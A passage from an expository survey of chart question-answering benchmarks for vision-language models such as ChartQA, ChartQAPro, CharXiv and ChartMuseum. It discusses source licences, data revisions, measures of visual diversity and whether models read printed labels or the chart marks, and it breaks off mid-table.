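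- Pew has not changed its terms since 2018. Pew Research Center's *Terms of Use* (2018) let people copy, alter and even sell its content, as long as they credit Pew and don't suggest that it endorses anything. They do forbid "unauthorized spidering" and scraping, so Pew's charts raise the same question about crawlers as Statista's. They have no clause on AI training.
- Our World in Data publishes its own charts and data under a Creative Commons licence that allows any use with attribution. Data that it takes from others stays under the original owner's terms.
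- The OECD adopted the same kind of licence for most of its data and publications in July 2024. Before that, it charged for some of them.

A team building a benchmark like ChartQA today could use charts from the OECD and Our World in Data with few concerns about permission, but would need Statista's written agreement to collect its charts on ChartQA's scale. A benchmark built without Statista would probably have a larger share of line charts and fewer data labels. Some researchers still use Statista on a smaller scale, as Zhang and colleagues did for CRBench. Statista's terms allow people to look up and retrieve charts manually, one at a time.

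Licences can also restrict what researchers do with an image once they have it. Statista lets anyone republish its free daily infographics, even commercially, but only in their original form. One useful experiment is to erase a chart's data labels and check whether a model can still answer questions about it. Researchers could share edited Pew charts with others who wanted to repeat the test, but not edited Statista infographics.

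### When a publisher revises its figures

Published statistics change after a chart appears. A statistical office may revise its first estimate of a country's output when companies send in late returns, and actual sales figures replace market forecasts. Sometimes a new definition changes every figure in a series. Pew's results are more stable because nobody can repeat a survey from 2015, but each new survey adds a point to the trend line. Statista describes its data as "expanded and updated daily" and reserves the right to change or withdraw material without notice.

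ChartQA's images and answer key are fixed, so an answer that was correct when the team saved the chart is still correct for that image, even if the figures have since changed. Problems arise when a model takes its answer from a source other than the image.

In the bicycle chart, the bar for Brant in 2010 stands at 35%. A year later, the statistical office finds some missing questionnaires and corrects the figure to 36%. A model that has learned the corrected figure from a newer article and answers 36 would still be marked correct, because ChartQA's 5% rule allows any answer from 33.25 to 36.75.

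If the question instead asks how many percentage points Brant's share fell between 2010 and 2020, the stored answer is 5, because the original figures are 35% and 30%. The rule accepts 4.75 to 5.25, so a model that uses the corrected 2010 figure of 36% answers 6 and is marked wrong. The one-point revision is about 3% of the original figure but 20% of the difference, so subtraction questions are much more sensitive to revisions than questions that ask for a single value. Nearly all of ChartQA's subtraction questions are in its human-written half.

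An outdated answer key can thus mark a model wrong for giving the current figure and credit one that reproduces the old figure from its training data. The problem is worse if the model can search the web or use a service like Statista's, since it will then tend to find the latest number. Adding "according to the chart" to each question would make clear which figure is wanted. Researchers can also use revisions to test whether a model is reading the chart. If it gives the revised number for an old chart, and that number is too far from the drawn value to be a reading error, it probably did not get the answer from the image.

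Revisions cause a different problem for datasets that store links to charts instead of the images. A developer might choose links to avoid republishing someone else's work. Statista's terms are one reason to do so, because they let visitors without a paid account display only a small amount of material and require a link back to its website. But the linked page can change. If an annual update changes the highest value in a line chart, a model that reads the current chart correctly will be marked wrong because the dataset still has the old answer.

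## Variety of chart styles and topics

Newspapers, companies, scientists and government offices draw charts, and few look like Statista's. A high ChartQA score supports a claim about how well a model reads these charts only if they resemble the ones in the benchmark, which is the first of the five premises. Since 2024, researchers have tested this premise with benchmarks they describe as more diverse.

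"Diverse" can mean that a benchmark draws on many sources, contains many types of chart, varies in visual style or covers many subjects. These don't have to go together. If a hundred newspapers printed the same bicycle data as plain blue bars, there would be a hundred sources but only one style. If one newspaper printed the data as both a bar chart and a map with bicycle icons, the type and style would vary while the source and subject stayed the same.

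### ChartQAPro

*CHARTQAPRO* (Masry, Islam and colleagues, 2025) is a successor to ChartQA designed to be more varied in every way. It has 1,341 charts and 1,948 questions. Three of ChartQA's five authors worked on it.

The team took 105 charts from Pew, 25 from Our World in Data, 25 from the Public Policy Institute of California and 188 from Tableau Public, a site where anyone can publish interactive charts. The other 998 came from the wider web. Members of the team had gathered 41,000 chart images from news sites and Google Images for earlier projects. They picked about 800 of these by hand for variety and image quality, and added about 200 infographics. They left out single bar and line charts, the kind that makes up most of ChartQA, when choosing from Pew and the California institute.

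A third of the images have layouts that ChartQA lacks. Of these, 258 are dashboards, which put several charts and key figures on one screen, and 190 are infographics, which combine charts with text and drawings to tell a story. The dashboards are screenshots, so a model can't filter the data as a person using the dashboard could.

Nine team members produced the questions. They wrote some examples, had GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude generate more, then removed simple lookups and rewrote unclear questions. The paper calls the questions "human-written", although models drafted some of them. A second team member then answered each question. The two answers matched 66% of the time, and the two team members settled the rest by discussion.

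There are five types of questions. The examples below are about the bicycle chart, and the scores are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the 21 models in the paper.

| Type | Questions | Example | Score, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoid | 1,081 | How many points more did Corley's share rise than Aldby's? (12) | 53.61 |
| Conversational | 311 | Which town's share fell? (Brant) And by how many points? (5) | 43.84 |
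| Fact-checking | 244 | Corley overtook Brant between 2010 and 2020. (True) | 65.16 |
| Multiple-choice | 214 | How many towns were above 40% in 2020: 0, 1, 2 or 3? (2) | 78.03 |
| Hypothetical | 98 | If Corley's share rose by as much again, what would it be? (68%) | 46.11 |

Some questions can't be answered from the chart, and the model should reply "unanswerable". For the bicycle chart, such a question might be how many households in Brant own a bicycle, since the chart gives only percentages. The paper doesn't state how many questions are unanswerable, but it gives separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions, and their weighted average matches the overall scores only if about 19% of the questions, or roughly 370, are unanswerable. By the same method, about 260 questions come with a paragraph of text beside the chart.

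Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55.81% overall on ChartQAPro, compared with 90.5% on ChartQA. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 53.66% and GPT-4o 41.68%. The best open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, scored 37.17%, and models built specifically for charts scored below 14%. Much newer models have since replaced all of these, but the size of Claude's drop is still usually cited as evidence that ChartQA's charts were too uniform.

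### Counting sources

The ChartQAPro preprint gives the number of chart sources as 157, but the version published by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) gives 99. According to an appendix, 157 was the number of websites on the initial search list, many of which supplied no chart to the final set. *CharTool* (2026), a paper about a chart-reading method, repeats the older figure.

The ACL version also lists the sources with their chart counts. The list has 98 entries, one fewer than the number given in the abstract. The largest is "Google", with 276 charts. Google is a search engine, so these charts must have come from an unknown number of publishers. Tableau Public is second and Pew third, and the three supply 42% of the charts. Most of the others are English-language news sites, from the *Mercury News* in California with 27 charts to the *Irish Times* with one.

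The number of sources doesn't show how evenly they contribute charts. One measure of this is the chance that two charts picked at random come from the same source. In ChartQA the chance is about 80%, because Statista supplies so many of the charts. In ChartQAPro, two random charts have about a 7% chance of sharing an entry on the source list, and the true figure is lower because the entries for "Google" and Tableau Public each cover many chart makers. By this measure ChartQAPro is far more varied than ChartQA, whether the correct count of its sources is 98, 99 or 157.

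Source counts can also make a benchmark look narrower than it is. Masry and colleagues count one source for CharXiv, a benchmark by Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024). That source is arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, and each team draws its own figures. CharXiv's 2,323 charts come from papers posted between 2020 and 2023 in eight subjects, including physics, mathematics and economics.

Scientific figures differ from the charts of statistical publishers in audience, labelling and layout. Scientists draw them for specialists, who can consult the caption and the paper for whatever the figure leaves out. Labels often contain abbreviations or Greek letters. About 61% of CharXiv's figures have more than one panel, and neighbouring panels may share a legend or axis.

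Each CharXiv figure comes with five questions. Four are descriptive questions from a set of 19 templates, such as what an axis's label is, and one of the four has no answer. The fifth is a reasoning question that a graduate student wrote, or adapted from a model's suggestions, so that it needs no knowledge of the field. GPT-4o answered 84.5% of the descriptive questions correctly but only 47.1% of the reasoning questions, so it could usually name the parts of an unfamiliar kind of figure but often couldn't work out what they showed together. Some descriptive tasks were also hard. When asked for the total number of labelled ticks on the two axes, 20 of the 24 models scored below 10%.

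### Chart types

Despite its wider range, ChartQAPro still consists mostly of bar and line charts, which make up 32% and 26% of its images. Many of its dashboards also contain bars and lines. There are 30 area charts, 29 pie charts, eight scatter plots and seven bubble charts. The published scores for scatter plots and bubble charts are based on too few images to mean much.

The mix of chart types affects scores slightly. On ChartQAPro, the four closed models (those whose developers keep the model files private) each scored 6 to 12 points higher on bar charts than on line charts. ChartQA has 84% bar charts and 13% line charts, which helps models' scores. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the gap was about seven points, so doubling ChartQA's share of line charts at the expense of bar charts would lower its score by only about one point.

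Names such as "bar chart" are also a crude way to describe what a reader has to do. *EncQA* (2025) sorts charts by encoding, the visual property that carries the data, such as position, length, area or colour. It sets the same task with different encodings. In one question, for example, the model has to find the circle whose area stands out from the rest. Nine models' scores on the same task varied significantly between encodings, and for many combinations of task and encoding, larger models did no better than smaller ones. A benchmark could contain ten named chart types and still hardly test whether a model can compare areas. ChartQAPro, for example, has only seven bubble charts.

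### Visual style and how to measure it

Masry and colleagues measured visual variety with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns an image into a vector, a long list of numbers, and images that would suit similar captions get vectors that point in similar directions. For two images with vectors **a** and **b**, the cosine distance is

1 − (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

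Masry and colleagues compared the variety of images in each benchmark by averaging the cosine distance between the vectors for every pair of images. This distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The average was 0.53 for ChartQAPro, 0.26 for ChartQA and 0.27 for CharXiv. Masry and colleagues write that these results "conclusively demonstrate" that ChartQAPro is more diverse.

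The figures show a large difference in how the images look to CLIP, but a high average distance doesn't guarantee many styles. Suppose a benchmark contained a thousand copies each of two posters, with a distance of 1 between the two. Half of the pairs would be identical and half would be at distance 1, so the average would be 0.5, almost as high as ChartQAPro's. ChartQAPro is clearly not like this, since its median distance is also higher than that of the other two benchmarks.

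CLIP also mixes style with subject. An infographic about whales, illustrated with whales, would be far from a plain bar chart about exports, even if both required a reader to compare the lengths of bars. CLIP can also miss small but important details, such as a swap of the two colours in the bicycle chart's legend. Erasing the data labels would also change the image only slightly, but readers would then have to estimate three values they could previously copy. CLIP's standard versions shrink each image to a few hundred pixels a side, which makes small labels illegible.

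A high average also doesn't show which charts a benchmark covers. *ChartBench* (2023) used CLIP to examine coverage, plotting the vectors of 10,000 random samples on a two-dimensional map. ChartQA is fairly uniform, but its real-world charts formed a region clearly apart from the synthetic datasets, so a narrow benchmark can still be the only one to cover a certain kind of chart.

The way CharXiv's charts were chosen partly explains its low value. To separate charts from photographs and diagrams, CharXiv used a model similar to CLIP and kept only images reasonably close to the average chart in existing benchmarks. This would have removed some of the most unusual charts. The next steps favored variety, because students looked at ten candidates at a time and picked one that differed from earlier choices, and the team then removed near-duplicates.

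Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores don't fall as the CLIP distance rises, as expected if visual variety made a benchmark hard. They also show no simple pattern by number of sources. The model's CharXiv score is probably for the reasoning questions only.

| Benchmark | Sources, as its authors or rivals count them | Average CLIP distance | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 4 | 0.26 | 90.50 |
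| MultiChartQA | 10 | Not reported | 77.72 |
| CharXiv | 1 | 0.27 | 60.20 |
| ChartQAPro | 99 | 0.53 | 55.81 |

ChartQA and CharXiv have almost the same CLIP distance, but Claude's scores on them are 30 points apart. ChartQAPro has twice CharXiv's distance, yet Claude scores only four points lower on it. CLIP distance is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, though four benchmarks are too few to rule out an effect of style, especially since their questions differ.

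Some style changes probably matter more than others. *ChartAB* (2025) tested how well five models could find the differences between similar charts when the colours, legend position or text style varied. Colour affected the models least, as long as they could tell the colours apart, and text style affected them most. This makes sense, because a model gets the names and the scale from the text. A benchmark with many colour schemes but only one font might therefore be a weak test, even if it looks varied to a person.

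### Subject matter

ChartQAPro's topics include politics, the economy, health, the environment and technology, much like ChartQA's. To compare the benchmarks, Masry and colleagues extracted the words printed in each chart and calculated the average distance between texts in the same way as for images. The average was 0.84 for ChartQAPro, 0.78 for CharXiv and 0.76 for ChartQA. A different model produced the text vectors, so the scale isn't the same as for images, but the benchmarks' averages are much closer together for text than for images. The paper gives no scores by topic, so it provides no direct evidence that unfamiliar topics made the questions harder.

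In CharXiv, Wang and colleagues found that every model did worse on descriptive questions about physics figures and better on those about economics, quantitative finance and electrical engineering. The reasoning scores had no such pattern. The questions require no specialist knowledge, so the difference is probably due to the kinds of figures physicists draw rather than to the models knowing too little physics. Because fields draw charts differently, the effects of subject and style are hard to separate.

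In some professions, reading a chart requires knowing the field's conventions. *Chartography* (2026) is a benchmark of 100 expert-written tasks about charts used at work, including an engineering design chart from the US Soil Conservation Service. On charts like these, a reader may have to know which curve to follow and which scale to use before reading off a value. The best model setup passed 45.0% of trials, though the score is low partly because the tasks were screened for difficulty against leading models. Still, *Chartography* traces the failures to reading the marks and to the conventions of each field, and ChartQA has almost nothing that tests knowledge of such conventions.

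Chart benchmarks have diversified less in language than in other ways. ChartQAPro's news sites come from a much wider range of countries than ChartQA's sources (India, Pakistan, Nigeria, South Africa, Singapore and Australia, as well as Britain and North America), but they publish mainly in English. *ViInfographicVQA* (2025), which presents a Vietnamese benchmark, criticizes infographic benchmarks in general for being mainly in English.

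### Infographics and sets of charts

News articles and reports often spread information over several charts. MultiChartQA tests this with 1,370 charts in sets of two or three, all from the same article or on the same topic. Besides Pew, the OECD, Our World in Data and arXiv, its sources include USAFacts, the World Economic Forum, the International Energy Agency and the polling company Gallup. Zhu and colleagues wrote all 2,000 questions by hand, in four types:

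- direct questions about one chart, such as "the second chart" (527)
- parallel questions, which ask for a separate fact from each of several charts (617)
- comparisons between charts (581)
- sequential questions, in which the answer from one chart is needed to find the answer in another (275)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 77.72% overall on this benchmark but only 62.55% on the sequential questions. It did much better here than on ChartQAPro, even though every question came with several charts from a fairly mixed group of publishers.

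Most questions in MultiChartQA identify the relevant chart, a hint that real readers seldom get. In *Beyond Single Plots*, Efat, Song and Tavanapong (2026) tested how much this helps. They replaced phrases such as "the first chart" with "the chart" in 365 direct questions from MultiChartQA. Each model answered every question twice, once with only the relevant chart and once with the whole set merged into a single image. Three closed models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, scored 27 to 37 points lower with the merged image.

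The comparison keeps the question, the answer and the relevant chart the same, but removing "first" can make a question ambiguous. If three charts each have a legend, "How many items are in the chart's legend?" could refer to any of them. Part of the drop, perhaps a large part, therefore comes from unclear questions rather than from difficulty in reading several charts. Merging the charts may also have contributed to the drop by making the text smaller.

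The same researchers built PolyChartQA, a benchmark with 534 multi-panel figures from computer science papers and 2,694 questions. Most models did better on figures that mixed chart types than on figures whose panels were all of one type, possibly because different panels are easier to tell apart. Accuracy also depended on who wrote the questions. GPT-4.1 got 86% of the model-written questions right but 59% of those written by a person. It had drafted the model-written questions itself, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash also scored higher on them, by 9 and 12 points. ChartQAPro's questions, many of which began as drafts by models, might have been even harder if people had written them all.

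*LongChart VQA* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on sets of 3 to 18 synthetic charts. A program kept the figures consistent across each set, so that a chart of growth rates would match a chart of the underlying values. The best model, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, scored 85.76%. When the team removed charts that showed intermediate results, models had fewer images to look at but more to calculate. Their accuracy fell, so long calculations were a bigger obstacle for them than large numbers of charts. With the intermediate charts removed, the models averaged 33.8% on questions that needed five steps of calculation and 15.3% on those that needed more than six.

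*ChartGalaxy++* (2026) is a benchmark for infographics, with 1,266 questions about 1,000 images. Its authors wrote 200 questions by hand and had GPT-6 Astra produce more of the same kind, and three authors checked each new question. Many questions require matching, such as finding which country has a certain value in one year and then reading that country's value in another. In an infographic, the two values may be in different parts of the image, with drawings between them.

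### Why Claude's score fell by 35 points

Masry and colleagues attribute the gap between ChartQA and ChartQAPro scores to the new benchmark's greater diversity and complexity, and suggest that older benchmarks overstated progress because they were too uniform. Variety may well have contributed, but the charts, questions, prompts and scoring all changed together, so the two overall scores can't show how much, though the detailed scores make some explanations unlikely.

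The complex layouts of dashboards and infographics, though the most visible novelty, probably did not cause most of the 35-point fall. If they had, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on single charts should have stayed close to 90%. In the preprint, it scored 54.63% on single charts, 57.42% on dashboards and 59.30% on infographics, and the other three closed models' scores followed the same order. Claude may not be better at infographics, since there were only about 270 questions on them and the margin of error is around six points.

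Several smaller open models did worse on the complex layouts. Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, scored 37.18% on single charts and 31.61% on dashboards. A finer breakdown would help, because an infographic can contain one chart or several. *InfoDet* (2025) sorted ChartQAPro's images by hand, both as plain or infographic and as single or multiple, before testing newer models on them.

New chart types don't explain the fall either. On bar charts alone, Claude scored 58.23%, still 32 points below its ChartQA score. The new question types can't be the main reason, because Claude scored only 53.61% on factoid questions, the type most like ChartQA's. Leaving out the unanswerable questions would raise its overall score by less than two points.

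The prompt had a larger effect, about 12 points on the same charts and questions. Claude scored 43.58% when it had to give only the final answer, 55.81% when it could reason step by step and 48.05% when it had to write a program. The 90.5% on ChartQA appears to come from earlier reports, and the ChartQAPro paper doesn't specify the prompt used. The scoring rules also differ, for example for years and nearly correct words.

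What remains is that the individual charts and questions are harder. The team left out plain charts and removed simple lookups, while half of ChartQA's test set consists of generated questions, most of which are lookups. Removing lookups from ChartQA, however, wouldn't bring its scores anywhere near ChartQAPro's. Mukhopadhyay, Qidwai and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Truth*, divided ChartQA's test questions by complexity. Complex charts were again those with more than two columns of data, and complex questions took more than one step. These are GPT-4o's scores on the human-written questions:

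| | Simple question | Complex question |
|---|---|---|
| Simple chart | 88.59 | 88.22 |
| Complex chart | 81.82 | 83.29 |

Complex charts lowered GPT-4o's score by five to seven points, while complex questions barely lowered it. Even on complex questions about complex charts, it scored 83%, about twice its 42% on ChartQAPro. So ChartQAPro must contain difficulties that these two categories don't capture, such as longer calculations, crowded charts or values without labels. Masry and colleagues examined 150 errors and found that the closed models' main problem was misreading values, most often on crowded charts and charts without printed values.

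#### Experiments that change less at once

Wang and colleagues ran a small experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of the charts. They took 174 questions from FigureQA, DVQA and ChartQA and made two new versions of the set. In one, they kept the charts and wrote new questions. In the other, they replaced the charts with arXiv figures of similar complexity and asked the same types of question.

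The closed models scored about the same on all three sets. Many open models, which had trained on ChartQA's or DVQA's training data, did much worse on both new versions. SPHINX V2 fell the most, from 63.2% to 28.7%, when only the questions changed. The first premise therefore seems to hold better for some models than for others. An unfamiliar style did little harm to the strongest models of 2024, but a model trained on one benchmark's charts and questions could fail on slightly different ones. The sample was small, though, and because the new charts were no more complex than the old ones, the results can't show how the models would have done on a crowded dashboard.

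Mukhopadhyay and colleagues redrew ChartQA's charts from their data tables, changing the colours, patterns, gridlines, legend positions or chart type. They kept the questions and data the same, and report that even the best models' accuracy dropped substantially. The apparent conflict with Wang and colleagues' result may arise because some of the new designs are harder for anyone to read. If the bicycle chart's bars for 2010 and 2020 were stacked, a reader would have to subtract to find the upper value. Redrawing a chart can also remove its data labels. A drop in accuracy after such changes shows that the new chart is harder, but its unfamiliar style may have little to do with the drop.

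A better test of style would use one data table to draw several charts that differ in a single respect, then ask the same questions about each. For example, the bicycle chart could appear with vertical and horizontal bars, or in Statista's colours and a newspaper's. Every version would need the same data labels, unless the researchers were testing labels, and every question would have to work for every version. "What is the value of the shortest orange bar?" would not work if one version had blue bars. The model, prompt and scoring rule would also have to stay the same. *Chartographer* (2026) changes the data and keeps the design, so it can't measure the effect of style.

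Redrawn charts lose the choices that a real designer made, so researchers would also need a test with published charts. They could sample charts from ChartQA and ChartQAPro and have the same people write two sets of questions for each sample, one with the short factual questions typical of ChartQA and one with the harder questions typical of ChartQAPro. If scores across the four groups of questions fell mainly when the charts changed, the variety or complexity of the charts would better explain the drop. If they fell mainly when the question type changed, the questions would be the better explanation. With 1,000 questions in each group, chance could account for a difference of about four points between any two groups, which is small compared with the 35-point drop.

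Neither experiment would show that a benchmark's charts resemble the charts people see. ChartQAPro selected for variety and avoided plain charts, but plain bar and line charts are common in everyday reading. A more representative benchmark would have to sample charts in proportion to how often people see them, and might well contain more simple charts than ChartQAPro and fewer Statista charts than ChartQA.

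## Reading printed text versus reading the marks

A model can answer many questions about a chart from the words and numbers printed on it. A high score is therefore evidence that a model can read the marks only if a good share of the questions require reading them, as the one about Corley's unlabelled bar for 2010 does. ChartQA has few such questions.

### Textual and visual reasoning

Tang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ChartMuseum*, which introduces a benchmark of the same name, separate two kinds of reasoning about charts.

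Textual reasoning means answering from the words and numbers printed in the chart, by steps that a text-only model could take. It includes copying a data label or legend entry and applying any logic or arithmetic to the copied text. Copying requires some vision, but Tang and colleagues treat text in an image as ordinary text.

Visual reasoning means answering a question from the position, length, colour or shape of a chart's marks. It covers cases where looking is quicker and more natural than working the answer out in words. Tang and colleagues call it visual extraction when it produces a number, such as a bar's value estimated from the axis.

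Their examples show where the boundary lies:

| Task | What the reader does | Kind of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Give the share of a pie slice labelled "37%" | Copies the label | Textual |
| Give the value of an unlabelled bar | Compares its top with the axis and gets about 37 | Visual extraction |
| Judge whether a scatterplot shows a strong correlation | Sees whether the points lie close to a line | Visual |
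| Find the higher of two bars | Compares the tops, or works out both values and compares those | Visual or textual |

To judge the scatterplot without looking at its shape, a reader would have to write down the coordinates of many points and calculate a correlation. The case of the two bars is less clear because, as with the Brazil question, we can't tell from the answer which method the reader used.

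Whether a question is textual or visual also depends on the chart. "Which town had the lowest share?" is textual when asked about the bicycle chart's orange bars, which have data labels, but visual when asked about its grey bars, which don't.

### Answering ChartQA from its printed text

Tang and colleagues measured how well a model could answer ChartQA questions from printed text alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, first copied out the text on each chart, including the title, the caption and any data labels. It wasn't given the question at this stage, so it couldn't select the relevant facts. It could also note colours, but was instructed not to estimate unprinted values. The same model then answered the question from this text, without the image.

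Claude scored 74.1% this way, compared with 87.4% with the image. The 2022 T5 experiments also left out the image, but they supplied the underlying data table, which can include values that the chart doesn't print. With only the printed text, Claude could still answer about three-quarters of the questions. This fits with Statista's charts, which print a value on most bars and supply about three-quarters of the test questions.

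Simple lookups can't fully explain the result. If the score covers the whole test set, Claude must have answered at least 48% of the human-written questions correctly from the text, even if it got every generated question right. Many of the questions that crowdworkers wrote to be "visual" or compositional can therefore be answered from the text.

The 74.1% shows only that Claude wouldn't have to read the marks, not that it ignores them when it has the image. It may well compare two bars by eye even when their values are printed above them.

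The copied text also involved some visual reading. To record that Corley's figure for 2020 is 44, a model has to match the number to the orange bar below it, the bar to the word "Corley" beneath, and the colour orange to 2020 in the legend. A bare list of the chart's numbers would be much less useful. The 74.1% therefore includes some use of position and colour, but no estimating from the axis.

The remaining gap of 13 points, about 330 questions, isn't an exact count of ChartQA's visual questions either. If Claude missed a label while copying, a textual question would be counted as visual. Claude may also have answered some questions correctly from the text but wrongly from the image, which would make the gap smaller.

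### ChartMuseum

For ChartMuseum, 13 computer scientists wrote 1,162 questions about 928 charts from 184 websites, without using a language model. The charts include scientific figures, infographics and some unconventional designs. Each question took about 20 minutes of work, compared with the few minutes that ChartQA's crowdworkers had. The 20 minutes included choosing the chart and a review by another researcher, who answered the question independently.

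Every question had to have at least four possible answers, which ruled out yes-or-no questions. It also had to have exactly one correct answer, so the team never asked for an estimated value. If a chart had no data labels, they asked for a comparison instead, such as which line rises most steeply.

On ChartMuseum, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 61.3% with the image and 15.2% with the copied text alone. People who looked at the text confirmed that it didn't contain enough information to answer the questions, even when it was complete. The premise that a model has to read the marks therefore holds much better for ChartMuseum than for ChartQA.

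#### Results by type of question

The writers also sorted their questions by the reasoning they call for. These are the scores of six models on the 1,000 test questions, in per cent:

| Model | Visual (510) | Visual and textual together (133) | Either one (234) | Textual (123) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3 | 64.7 | 70.1 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.6 | 55.6 | 69.2 | 88.6 | 60.3 |
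| GPT-4.1 | 37.1 | 53.4 | 54.3 | 78.9 | 48.4 |
| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 45.1 | 50.9 | 65.9 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 30.4 | 35.3 | 42.3 | 68.3 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.4 | 24.8 | 36.3 | 41.5 | 26.8 |

(The paper gives Claude's overall score as 61.3% in one place and 60.3% in another, without explaining the difference.)

Each of these models scored 22 to 42 points lower on visual questions than on textual ones. Tang and colleagues put the drop at "35% to 55%", but the 35% is in percentage points, while the 55% is relative to the score on textual questions.

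The visual questions concern different charts from the textual ones, but they weren't harder for people, who got 56 of 57 right in a sample. Extended thinking made little difference to Claude, which gained two points on visual questions and lost two on textual ones. All of these models date from May 2025 or earlier. The scores of later models belong in a discussion of how quickly benchmarks saturate.

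The categories sometimes overlap. One "textual" question uses a chart of the cost of 100 calories against calories per gram for various foods, and asks which meat gives the most grams for five dollars. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini solved it by estimating each dot's position on the two axes and multiplying. The multiplication is textual, but it uses values extracted visually. Questions like this may be why Claude scored only 15.2% from the copied text, although the writers had marked 36% of the questions as textual or solvable either way.

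#### Where the models went wrong

Tang and colleagues examined 50 errors by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 50 by Gemini 2.5 Pro, excluding errors on textual questions. Misread words, misunderstood questions and faulty arithmetic contributed to only 6% of Claude's errors and 2% of Gemini's. Far more often, the models picked the wrong mark, compared marks incorrectly or lost track of a line.

In 16% of its errors, Claude used an unsuitable method. It tried to read exact values when a comparison by eye would have been enough, or it gave up because the values weren't printed. Gemini sometimes made the first mistake with bars, estimating two heights badly when it only had to see which was taller.

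Converting a chart into numbers works well when the numbers are printed. In one example, the task is to find which US city spends the largest fraction of income on rent, using a chart that draws a blue bar for rent over an orange bar for income. A person can see that blue covers almost all of New York's orange bar. Claude divided the printed rent by the printed income, city by city, and reached the same answer. Without printed figures, it would have had to estimate two values for every city, and any errors would have carried over into the fractions.

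#### Charts with no text to copy

In a separate experiment, Tang and colleagues drew synthetic charts with no text. They used 13 questions and five chart types (histograms, density curves, lines, scatterplots and violin plots, which show a distribution as a shape of varying width). One question was which histograms have a long tail on the left. Each image contained three to nine plots, placed side by side in one version and on top of one another in the other.

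As the number of histograms grew, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell steadily in both versions, while the accuracy of two human volunteers hardly changed. With the other chart types, Claude's accuracy fell or levelled off, usually at or below the human level. The wording was the same for three plots as for nine, so a word such as "left-skewed" can't explain the decline. More plots made the visual task itself harder for Claude. The experiment tested no other model, so it doesn't show how common the problem was.

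### Removing or swapping the image

A model that never looks at the marks can still answer correctly in three ways. It can guess from the question, which gives it an even chance with "Was the share in 2010 higher in Aldby or in Brant?" It can know the statistic already, for instance because Pew's report on Brazil was in its training data. Or it can read the printed text. Each kind of experiment rules out different methods:

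| Method | Image removed | Only the printed text supplied | Data labels erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing from the question | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Knowing the statistic | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Reading the printed values | Impossible | Possible | Impossible |
| Reading the marks | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |

Claude's 74.1% on ChartQA could therefore include answers it guessed or remembered, as well as answers based on text it had read. A test without any image or text from the chart helps show how much of the score might come from guessing and memory.

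#### DatBench

Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, ran such a test while building DatBench, a cleaned-up collection of 33 existing datasets. They gave 27 fairly small models (1 to 10 billion parameters) the questions without the images. The chart questions came from ChartQA, ChartQAPro, CharXiv and InfoVQA, a dataset of questions about infographics.

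They removed 5,873 of the 12,248 chart questions, or 48%, because at least one model had answered correctly without the image. This sounds as if models could do half of the work blind, but the rule was very strict. With 27 models, a question has 27 chances of a lucky answer. If each model had a 2.4% chance of getting any given question right, and the models guessed independently, the share of questions with at least one correct answer would be

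1 − (1 − 0.024)²⁷ ≈ 0.48.

The 48% is compatible with very low scores for each model. Because real models make similar guesses, their individual scores were probably higher than 2.4%, but the count alone doesn't show by how much.

The figure also covers all four datasets together. Joshi and colleagues describe ChartQA and its relatives as having "near-zero blind solvability" but report that a large fraction of CharXiv's descriptive questions, which make up a third of the pool, can be answered without the image. One in four of these descriptive questions has no answer, so a model that always replied "not applicable" would get about a quarter of them right.

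Removing the questions that models could answer without seeing the image barely changed the chart scores. Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the 27 models, scored 71.8% on the original chart questions and 68.4% after the cleaning, which also removed a few hundred flawed questions. On the datasets of general images, mostly photographs, its score fell from 78.9% to 59.8%. Guessing and prior knowledge seem to inflate scores much less for charts than for photographs, where a model can often assume, for example, that a toilet is white.

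Most of Claude's 74.1% on ChartQA probably came from reading the printed text. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Claude is a much larger model than those in DatBench and may have memorized more published statistics.

#### Lookups, compositional questions and yes-or-no questions

*What Do Chart Question Answering Benchmarks Measure?*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, compares models' answers to ChartQA and PlotQA questions when they are given the right chart, no chart, or another question's chart.

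Accuracy on lookup questions fell most when the image was missing. Accuracy on compositional questions fell less, but still substantially, and the effect on yes-or-no questions varied. The results with the wrong chart suggest that lookup and compositional answers depend on the matching image, and that having a different chart doesn't help.

The order doesn't have to mean that lookups involve more visual reasoning. A model can guess a yes-or-no answer more easily than a figure such as 1,137. Compositional questions may also have lost less because models got fewer of them right with the image. Most of ChartQA's lookups have answers printed on the chart, so a model needs the image but hardly needs to judge the height of a bar. A large drop without the image therefore doesn't prove that a model reads marks.

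Neither this study nor DatBench separates guessed answers from memorized ones. Researchers could do so by giving models open-ended questions, without images, about both published statistics and invented ones. The two sets would be equally hard to guess, so a model that did better on the published statistics must have memorized some of them.

### Charts without data labels

Charts that print no values test the reading of marks more directly. ChartBench contains many such charts, and two models built for charts, ChartVLM and ChartLlama, scored 12% and 21% on it. These scores are weak evidence that missing labels make charts harder for models, because ChartLlama also scored only 14% and 19% on CharXiv's two sets of questions, and CharXiv's figures were not selected for lacking labels.

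CRBench is more useful because every one of its questions asks for a value that isn't printed. Zhang and colleagues count an estimate as correct if it is within 2% of the true value. For Corley's bar of 20% in 2010, a model would have to answer between 19.6 and 20.4, whereas ChartQA's rule accepts anything from 19 to 21. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Charts | People | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
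|---|---|---|---|---|
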